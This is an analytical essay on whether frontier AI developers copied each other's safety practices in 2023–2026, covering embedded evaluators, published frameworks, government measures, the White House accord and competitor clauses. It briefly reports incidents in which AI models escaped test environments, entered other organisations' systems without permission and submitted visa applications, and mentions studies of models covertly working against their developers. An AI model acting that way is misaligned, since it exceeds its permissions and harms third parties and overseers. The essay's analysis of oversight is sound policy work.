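Embedded evaluation is the best candidate for a demanding practice that developers copied from each other. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, adds that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in.

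On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving a team of outsiders continuing access (Amodei, 2026). The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

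Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to posts in which five company leaders called for embedded evaluators. According to the times encoded in the posts' identification numbers, Musk posted about an hour after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI after two and a half hours, Hassabis after nine, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft the next day.

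Carrying it out took longer. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Its six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material but cannot veto their conclusions.

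OpenAI began on 22 September by publishing four areas that it wanted evaluators to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One of the principles gives the company time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Terms |
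|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's models and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access; some redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
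| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's, and narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, says that none of the four can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the access to deepen.

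Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and concludes that the programme is welcome but doesn't meet Altman's pledge, which seems right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain in public what limited its work. This is a useful protection, because if OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, readers can at least learn that it refused.

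More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the open letter, which offers a standard for comparing the two companies. It asks that evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, and OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of this. It also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Besides METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture, which does not meet this condition. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Since December 2025, the two have also had a joint business group that helps large companies adopt Claude, so Accenture earns money when Claude sells well.

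No other developer appears to have followed yet. By early December 2026, no public arrangement of this kind was apparent at Google, SpaceX or Microsoft, whose leaders had called for embedded evaluators in September, or at Meta. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor who visits once a year and reads documents would satisfy it, so all six companies could reach the third level of adoption without any new embedded evaluators.

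### The shape of the curves

The same six companies are a convenient group for plotting adoption over time. The table shows the share of them that had taken each step by each date, with xAI's record used for SpaceX.

| Date | Published a framework | Took part in a METR assessment | Had embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| December 2023 | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| May 2024 | 50% | 33% | 0% |
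| March 2025 | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| March 2026 | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| October 2026 | 100% | 67% | 17% |
| November 2026 | 100% | 67% | 33% |

Only publishing shows the slow start and sudden rise expected in a cascade. Three of the six companies published within eight months, none followed for most of a year, and then the other three published at almost the same time. Among the larger group of Seoul signatories, the share that had published made a similar jump, from 25 to 60 percent, and then leveled off.

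Seven companies published between September 2024 and March 2025, at least six of them in the month of the Seoul deadline. If each had picked one of the seven months at random, the chance of at least six choosing the same month would have been about 1 in 2,700, so the jump was not a coincidence.

Adoption of outside assessment, as measured by work with METR, rose in two steps three years apart. The second step might be slightly larger than the table shows, because xAI has given METR some access, but including xAI wouldn't make it a sudden rise.

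The adoption curve for embedded evaluators depends on whether it counts companies that have promised to accept them or companies that have done so. The number of companies making the promise rose from zero to five in about thirty hours, with no slow start. One company had accepted embedded evaluators after a month and two had after two months, on quite different terms, and no others followed for at least the next few weeks. Two adoptions are too few to show the shape of a curve, and a third or fourth early in 2027 would change it considerably.

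There is no adoption curve for testing itself. The AI Safety Index found three of seven companies testing seriously in July 2025, but a single reading can't show a trend. A curve would also be hard to build from older records, because a company that ran poor tests in 2023 and good ones in 2026 would count as an adopter throughout.

Developers hold back releases even more rarely, though some cases may not have become public. OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released them a few weeks later. In 2026 it delayed parts of Astra. The known cases are mostly delays of a few weeks, and they are too scattered to form an adoption curve.

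## Whether copying, government or accidents moved the developers

The number of published frameworks rose slowly at first and then suddenly, as it would in a cascade, but a shared deadline can produce the same curve. The main alternative to copying is a common cause, an outside event such as a law or an accident that moves many developers at once. If developers copy each other, persuading one or two of them to test more thoroughly could bring in the rest, whereas if governments and accidents move them, persuading one developer may change only that developer.

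### Why the curve can't settle the question

The economist Charles Manski calls this the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. An observer who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both. Watching longer wouldn't help, because all three explanations fit everything the observer sees.

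The mathematics, from Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, is simple for a single group. Let m be the share of developers that test, and g the share that would test because of outside pressure alone. Let β be the strength of peer influence, so that one more percentage point of testing in the group raises each developer's probability of testing by β points. Then m = g + βm, which gives

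m = g/(1 − β)

Suppose 60 percent of developers test. A law could have persuaded all of those developers, with β at 0, or it could have persuaded only 30 percent, with copying doubling its effect and β at 0.5. The 60 percent figure can't distinguish between these explanations. To estimate β, a researcher would have to compare groups that face different pressures, and even that works only under fairly special conditions. Frontier developers are more or less one group, which makes such a comparison difficult.

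Shalizi and Thomas (2010) reach a similar conclusion about networks in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. In their example, Ian jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Ian may be copying Joey. The two may be friends because they both like thrills, in which case Ian might have jumped anyway. Or the bridge may be collapsing. If Ian is copying Joey, stopping Joey would also stop Ian, but an observer who can't intervene can't tell which explanation is right.

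Their proof relies on hidden traits. Joey's past behaviour reveals something about Joey's traits and, because friends tend to have similar traits, something about Ian's. Ian's traits affect what Ian does, so Joey's behaviour helps to predict Ian's even if neither influences the other. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't solve this. The researcher has to measure the traits that matter or make strong assumptions about them.

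Similar people founded and staffed several of these companies, although developers don't choose which rivals to watch the way people choose friends. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. If people at both companies were already worried about dangerous capabilities, both might have tested early without either copying the other. Developers also share an environment of governments, investors and news, and *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats a shared environment as a separate source of false contagion.

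Large samples help a little with these problems. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study that matched users of an instant-messaging service on 46 characteristics, then compared those who had a friend on a new online service with those who didn't. They object that an unmeasured characteristic could still explain the result. There are only about ten frontier developers, too few for a researcher to match them on every characteristic that might matter.

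### Tests that could still help

Timing is the most obvious test. Developers who copy each other should adopt a practice soon after particular rivals do, whereas a common cause should make adoptions cluster around deadlines, laws and accidents. By this test, the Seoul deadline explains the jump in the number of frameworks in February 2025 much better than copying does. The cause of the earlier adoptions is less clear. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic, which looks like copying, but the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

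The timing test is nearly useless for the second half of 2026 because outside events were so frequent. Seven government actions and reported incidents between 2 June and 5 December have clear dates. About 70 percent of the days in that period fell within 30 days after one of them, even without counting the Hugging Face break-in. Almost anything a developer did that autumn could therefore look like a response to an outside event.

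A better test is to look at companies that the outside event doesn't cover. If a law binds five developers and a sixth also adopts the practice, the law is a less likely explanation for the sixth. Researchers can also see what happens when the outside pressure ends. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). At least six companies published frameworks the following month, so the practice didn't depend on that order, though it may have depended on the Seoul deadline or on European law.

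Manski lists experiments, people's stated reasons and their observed behaviour as the three sources of evidence on social influence. Nobody can run such experiments on developers. Their stated reasons are easy to find but not very trustworthy, since a company would rather describe itself as responsible than as obedient or imitative.

### What governments have asked for

| Measure | Date | Whom it covers | Legal force |
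|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with British and American testing institutes | From 2023 and 2024 | Developers that choose to take part | None |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Developers that sign | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the binding AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| US executive order | 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies | Binding on agencies only |
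| US cyber-testing framework | August 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | None |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Six signatories | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The European code tells developers how they can meet the AI Act's requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories promise to assess serious risks, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a research paper from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the code, but describes it as "highly contested" and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers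 that don't sign must still obey the Act, and the European Commission's power to fine developers under it was due to begin in August 2026.

California's law has more direct force. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain, so a developer with a weak framework can still comply. New York's law is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Congress could still weaken both laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

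In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI described its older, voluntary framework as still the foundation. The laws evidently led OpenAI to write a new document, but it's harder to say whether they led it to run any new tests.

The testing institutes have less power and more technical knowledge. In August 2024 the American institute, later called CAISI and now CAISSI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The shared date is what one would expect if the institute, rather than either company, set the pace. It didn't publish the agreements, so outsiders can't check what the companies agreed to do. Its independence is also in doubt. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that its staff were recently asked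 to report informally to a White House office.

The American government went further in June. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the executive order of 2 June the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The order, set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. That is longer than the few days or weeks outside testers have often had.

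But the order covers only hacking, and it explicitly rules out a mandatory licence or clearance. A developer can decline the test, or do badly on it and still release the model. The benchmark is classified, so the public may not learn of either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration had finished the testing framework by its August deadline and begun talks on what to do next.

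### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed, calls for four layers of protection. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the first is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from accessing computer systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work, the third is an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and the fourth is an independent board committee that oversees everyone involved. The signatories don't promise to delay or cancel a release if the controls fail.

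Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the other companies agreed to it. No Chinese or European developer signed either. The accord contains no penalties and originally had no dates. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The dates came on 3 December, after officials met the six companies. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form its internal team and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also committed to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that date.

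These deadlines allow a fairly clean test of whether developers copy each other. If all six companies hire auditors in the last week of December, that will mostly reflect the deadline. Microsoft and Amazon have made no such promise. If they hire similar auditors in the following months, without a new law or contract requiring it, that would be much better evidence of copying.

The accord is also an awkward example of a common cause, because one of the companies drafted it. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He discussed it with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who helped gather support, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Administration officials helped with the text. These details make the accord look more like one company recruiting its peers,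 with the president as host, than a government moving six companies at once.

### The accidents of 2026

Three of the six signatories had reported accidents before they signed. The best known was OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face. Mascellino reports that Meta also disclosed a test in which models reached beyond their test environment, and that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from an evaluation and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Testing caused these accidents, so a company that responded with more tests of the same kind could have made the problem worse.

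| Company | Reported accidents | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and others | Paused some training for two weeks, strengthened protections before releasing Astra, named four embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic | Four cases by September | Gave a METR team continuing access |
| Meta | One, in August | Drafted the accord |
| Google, Nvidia, SpaceX | None in Mascellino's account | Signed the accord |

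OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that accepted embedded evaluators, had both reported accidents, while none of the three companies without a reported accident had accepted evaluators by early December. This seems to be only weak evidence that accidents were the cause, because two companies picked at random from the six would both have reported accidents one time in five. OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only developers on METR's list of partnership evaluations, which goes back to 2023. Their earlier willingness to let outsiders in could explain the pattern just as well, and it is the kind of prior trait that Shalizi and Thomas warn about.

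The order of events rules out the Hugging Face break-in as the cause of the American cyber-testing framework. Trump ordered the framework on 2 June, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, although the framework appeared a few weeks after the break-in became public. The accord is more likely to have been a response, since its clause about models that enter systems in unintended ways closely matches what had gone wrong.

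In the clearest case, in October, an accident at one company led the government to make a demand of the whole industry, without any developer copying another. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. A State Department spokesman had said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, and this incident prompted the directive. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

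The cause is harder to identify for embedded evaluators. Leaders of rival companies called for them within hours of Anthropic's announcement on 12 September, and no law or deadline fell on that day. This is probably the best evidence of peer influence in the record. But the accidents had given every leader a reason to say something, and the press had reported another Anthropic incident two days earlier. The accidents may have made the companies ready to act, and Anthropic's announcement may have determined when they spoke and what they asked for.

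### Whether warnings lead to change

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing before these accidents, argued that a crisis might be the only way to get serious international agreement on AI. The Chernobyl disaster led to nuclear safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. In their account, a visible shock changes the political consequences of doing nothing and briefly weakens those who would normally veto a change. The opportunity passes as attention moves on. The result depends on how people frame the event, who has the authority to act, whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main actors' incentives are compatible.

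The opposite worry is that organisations get used to warnings. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before the 1986 disaster, engineers knew that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but each shuttle that came back safely made the damage seem more acceptable. By the night before the launch, the people who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe. Engineers argued that the cold might make the seals fail and managers overruled them, but none of this required anyone to be reckless or dishonest.

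Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of such drift:

- Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success creates false confidence.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Overseers grow too close to those they oversee.

They find all four in AI development. Their closest parallel is probably Boeing, whose employees did much of the 737 MAX's safety certification on the regulator's behalf. AI developers likewise write their own frameworks and run most of the tests.

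We can't tell from either paper how often a warning leads to reform, because both rely on well-known disasters. Crises that led to nothing, and organisations that drifted without an accident, are less likely to become case studies. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure, and that the evidence from AI companies also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

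One proposed way to tell learning from drift is to look at how companies revise their policies. Companies that are learning should make revisions in response to new safety information, and their thresholds should become more precise or stricter. Companies that are drifting should make revisions after competitive events, and their policies should become more permissive. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause looks like drift by this test, because the policy became more permissive. OpenAI's pause in training and its stronger protections look like learning, because they followed an accident and made its practice stricter. A few revisions can't show whether companies are mostly learning or drifting, but anyone can repeat the test as more appear.

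Events so far in 2026 give somewhat more support to Wilkinson and colleagues. The accord came within about two months of a serious accident, and Anthropic had a METR team in place about a month after promising one, which would have been much harder if METR hadn't already existed. But Wilkinson and colleagues had binding international rules in mind, and the accord is a voluntary domestic agreement drafted by one of the regulated companies. It also does little to prevent the drift that worries Barkett and colleagues, who argue that organisations can complete every required safety process and still fail. They want safety staff to be able to stop a release without the approval of managers under pressure to ship. An internal team, an auditor and a board committee could all do their work properly under the accord without having that power.

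A weaker response to each new accident would be good evidence of drift. If OpenAI or another developer has an accident like the Hugging Face break-in in 2027 and publishes a report without pausing any training, its staff may have started to see such accidents as normal.

### Peer influence through legislation

Defenders of the contagion theory have a good reply to much of this. They can argue that early adopters wrote the first frameworks voluntarily and lawmakers then used them as a model. If so, Anthropic did influence its slower rivals, through California's legislature.

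The text of the Californian law suggests that legislators drew on what developers were already doing. It requires developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and mentions that these may have several tiers. It also requires them to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Legislators probably wouldn't have thought of tiered capability thresholds by themselves, but Anthropic and OpenAI had been using them since 2023. Developers have also asked for such laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws. A company that already pays for a safety practice has a commercial reason to want this, because a law that also binds its rivals removes the advantage they get from not paying for it.

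The number of early adopters may also affect legislation. Legislators can more easily require a practice that a dozen companies already follow, since it's hard for the industry to call it impossible. Voluntary adoption could therefore make a law more feasible, and the law could then bring in the remaining companies.

One problem with counting this as a cascade is that influence also ran from governments to companies. Two months before Anthropic published the first framework, seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models. Governments were asking for testing before any company had a framework to copy, so the companies may have been adding details to an existing idea.

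The other problem is that a law can pass without a critical mass of developers. It needs only a usable text and enough votes, and one good framework might have supplied the text. Companies that test because the law requires it aren't responding to how many of their peers have adopted testing, and they may stop if the law is repealed. A pioneer that wants to influence its rivals through legislation should therefore write rules that a legislator can copy, even if no other company is ready to follow.

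Lawmakers also tend to copy only the easier parts. California requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them, but it lets each company decide how dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back. The accord's signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. If Congress did so word for word, every large developer would have to hire an auditor, but the law wouldn't require any of them to delay a release.

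## What developers say they will do if rivals cut safeguards

Several developers have put in writing how their safeguards depend on what their rivals do. These provisions, called competitor clauses here, are the closest any developer has come to stating its own threshold. A stated threshold is in one way better evidence than one inferred from the order of adoption, because inferring a threshold requires assuming that the companies influenced each other. But a company may not act on the threshold it states.

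### The wording of the clauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, contains three commitments about competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary. Finally, if a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make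 a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which a rival is less careful. If another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

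Google DeepMind's position has become vaguer. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces it through successive versions of the company's framework. In February 2025, DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but kept the view that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. It also said it might adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security.

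| Clause | Rivals that must have strong safeguards | What the company does in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when far ahead | None | Delays its model until it has contained the risk |
| Anthropic, when rivals have similar models | All of those rivals | Matches or exceeds their safeguards, with delays if necessary |
| Anthropic, when a better safeguard is affordable | One | Makes an effort to match it |
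| OpenAI | All with similar models | Keeps its full safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | The whole industry, for some safeguards | Makes no specific promise |

Anthropic therefore has several thresholds, which depend on its lead and on how burdensome the safeguard is. They leave a large gap. If three companies have highly capable models and one of them has weak safeguards, for example, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't far ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in cases like this, but it doesn't promise one.

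### Whether a company could stop testing

None of these clauses lets a company stop testing. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluations of the models it covers, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI's clause applies only to safeguards, and OpenAI can't know which safeguards a model needs until it has tested the model. DeepMind's wording is also about safeguards. In terms of the four levels of adoption, holding back depends on rivals under these clauses, but testing does not.

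Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could keep testing every model but hold back fewer of them as rivals release similar ones. Meta's framework treats a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Once a rival has released a model that could do the same damage, Meta's model could get the same alarming test score and no longer count as critically dangerous. Microsoft compares its models with the open-weight models already available, and Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools. A company that drops a safeguard also has no further reason to test it.

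Developers can change or remove these clauses by revising the policies that contain them. Anthropic, for example, can revise its policy with its board's approval after consulting the trust that oversees the company.

### Misjudging a rival

A study by Williams and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen published frameworks compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models. These six came from the three companies above and from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had only a narrow exception for emergencies, and the first frameworks from OpenAI and DeepMind had none. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, and the other five companies followed between February and April 2025. They may have copied Anthropic, though three of them were publishing their first frameworks to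 meet the Seoul deadline.

The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can use an equally capable model that lacks them. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable but doubt that companies can tell when it is true. A company must establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough to matter, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own would add little to the total risk.

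Companies struggle with the first of these judgments even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A company judging a rival's model may have only benchmark scores and press releases, which can be exaggerated.

Safeguards are even harder to compare. A rival may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't study them, and querying the finished model won't reveal everything its developer did before release. Two companies can also get the same protection from different methods. Companies may also be biased, since each has a commercial reason to think its own safeguards are good and its rivals' are poor.

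Such errors don't cancel out, because overrating a rival's safeguards leaves a company's own safeguards as they are, while underrating them can permit the company to cut its own. The risk of underrating at least one rival grows with the number of rivals. Suppose OpenAI has five careful rivals and a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging each one careless. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously should reduce this chance, but no framework explains how the company would confirm them.

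Anthropic's matching commitment can fail for a similar reason. Suppose three competitors have highly capable models and all three are careful, but each has an independent 70 percent chance of convincing Anthropic that it is careful. The commitment would then apply 34 percent of the time. Evaluators embedded in more than one company might improve the odds, if their contracts let them compare what they see.

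Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions:

- People who want to cause harm must know about the rival's unsafe model.
- They must be able to switch to it easily.
- They must gain nothing from using the two models together.

They think the last is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. For accidents, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to the harm. The argument is weakest for loss of control. If one unsafe model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, a second one roughly doubles the chance that some model will.

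Other industries rarely reason this way. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would be very unlikely to persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more people. They also think a company that acknowledges a danger and then weakens a safeguard against it might increase its legal liability, because it could no longer call the harm unforeseeable.

### How standards could unravel

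A cascade can run in reverse, but one developer stopping does not always start one. Suppose six developers all test, and they need 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 other testers respectively to continue. If the developer that needs 5 stops testing, each of the others still sees four testers. None of them needs more than four, so they all keep testing.

If the developer that needs no others to test is the one that stops testing instead, the remaining five also see four others each, but one of them needs five, so it stops. The remaining four then see three others each, so the one that needs four stops. The developers that need three, two and one then stop in turn, leaving nobody testing.

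The number of developers still testing at the end always equals the number of other testers that the first developer to stop had needed. For example, if the developer that needs three others stops first, the two that need more also stop, and three remain. The unravelling is therefore most damaging when the most committed company stops first. An observer who saw six companies testing couldn't tell that all the testing depended on one of them. A climate alliance of banks fell apart in a similar way after large members left.

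If the most committed company resumed testing, the others would follow one at a time, because the example assumes that a company needs the same number of peers to be testing whether it is starting or continuing. In reality, a company that has disbanded its testing team may need more persuasion to restart than it would have needed to continue.

If each of six developers has a threshold of 5, meaning it keeps its safeguards only while all five others do, then any one departure leads the rest to follow, no matter who leaves first. This corresponds to what Williams and colleagues call a race to the bottom, in which one defector causes the others to weaken their safeguards quickly to avoid falling behind. OpenAI's clause has this kind of threshold, because one careless rival is enough to trigger it. If every company had such a clause, safeguards across the industry would depend on the least careful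 developer, which is also the one most likely to defect.

OpenAI's rule of keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits how far they can fall. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and six companies start at 80. If one drops to 40 and the others follow OpenAI's rule with a margin of 5 points, they could fall to 45. That would be a large loss, but they would stop there unless the first company cut its safeguards again. In the unravelling example, a company either tests or doesn't, so each one that drops out stops testing entirely.

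The rule works much less well when companies misjudge each other's safeguards. Suppose two companies take turns adjusting their safeguards, and each aims to stay 10 percent above the other but underestimates the other's safeguards by 20 percent. Each adjustment then sets one company's safeguards at 1.1 × 0.8, or 88 percent, of the other's, while both companies believe they are the more careful one. After five adjustments, the latest level is 53 percent of the original, and after ten it is 28 percent.

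This is close to the other danger in the GovAI study, which Williams and colleagues compare to a frog in slowly heated water. Each company makes a small cut that it can defend, and nobody notices the total. Unless OpenAI applies them loosely, its other conditions should prevent most of this, because a rival's slightly weaker safeguards would presumably still count as comparable, and OpenAI must announce each change.

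### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's commitment to safeguards did not appear to depend on what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, even if nobody else did.

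Anthropic's promise always had exceptions, and they broadened over time. In 2023, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could consider weaker safeguards if a rival reached one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary by someone at Anthropic, adds that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

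The February 2026 version changed the default. Previously, Anthropic had to wait unless it could show that a rival was careless. Now, except when it has a clear lead, it has to wait only if it can show that all its relevant rivals are careful. This matters a great deal because evidence about rivals is poor, and a lack of evidence now releases Anthropic from its promise instead of keeping the promise in force.

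Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first is that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The second reason is that the American government had put growth and competitiveness ahead of safety. The third is that a company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

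Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This goes beyond the lost sales in the payoff formula, because Anthropic is claiming that a lone pause could make the world less safe as well as make Anthropic poorer. The claim may be true, but it is convenient for Anthropic, and all six developers could make it at once if each considered itself more careful than average.

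The third reason is the most convincing of the three, because the promise required something impossible, so Anthropic could have kept it only by leaving the race. The first reason is weaker. Poor tests make it harder to persuade other companies and governments, as Anthropic says, but they are normally a reason for more caution, and Anthropic itself applied the stricter safeguards after an unclear result in 2025.

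The obvious criticism is that Anthropic no longer promises to pause if rivals keep going, which is when such a promise would be most useful. Anthropic also concedes that when it dropped the promise, no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. It could have kept a promise that sounded just as strict while setting easier standards for future models, and it deserves some credit for rejecting that option.

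GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new public reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. On balance, though, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises a company wouldn't keep.

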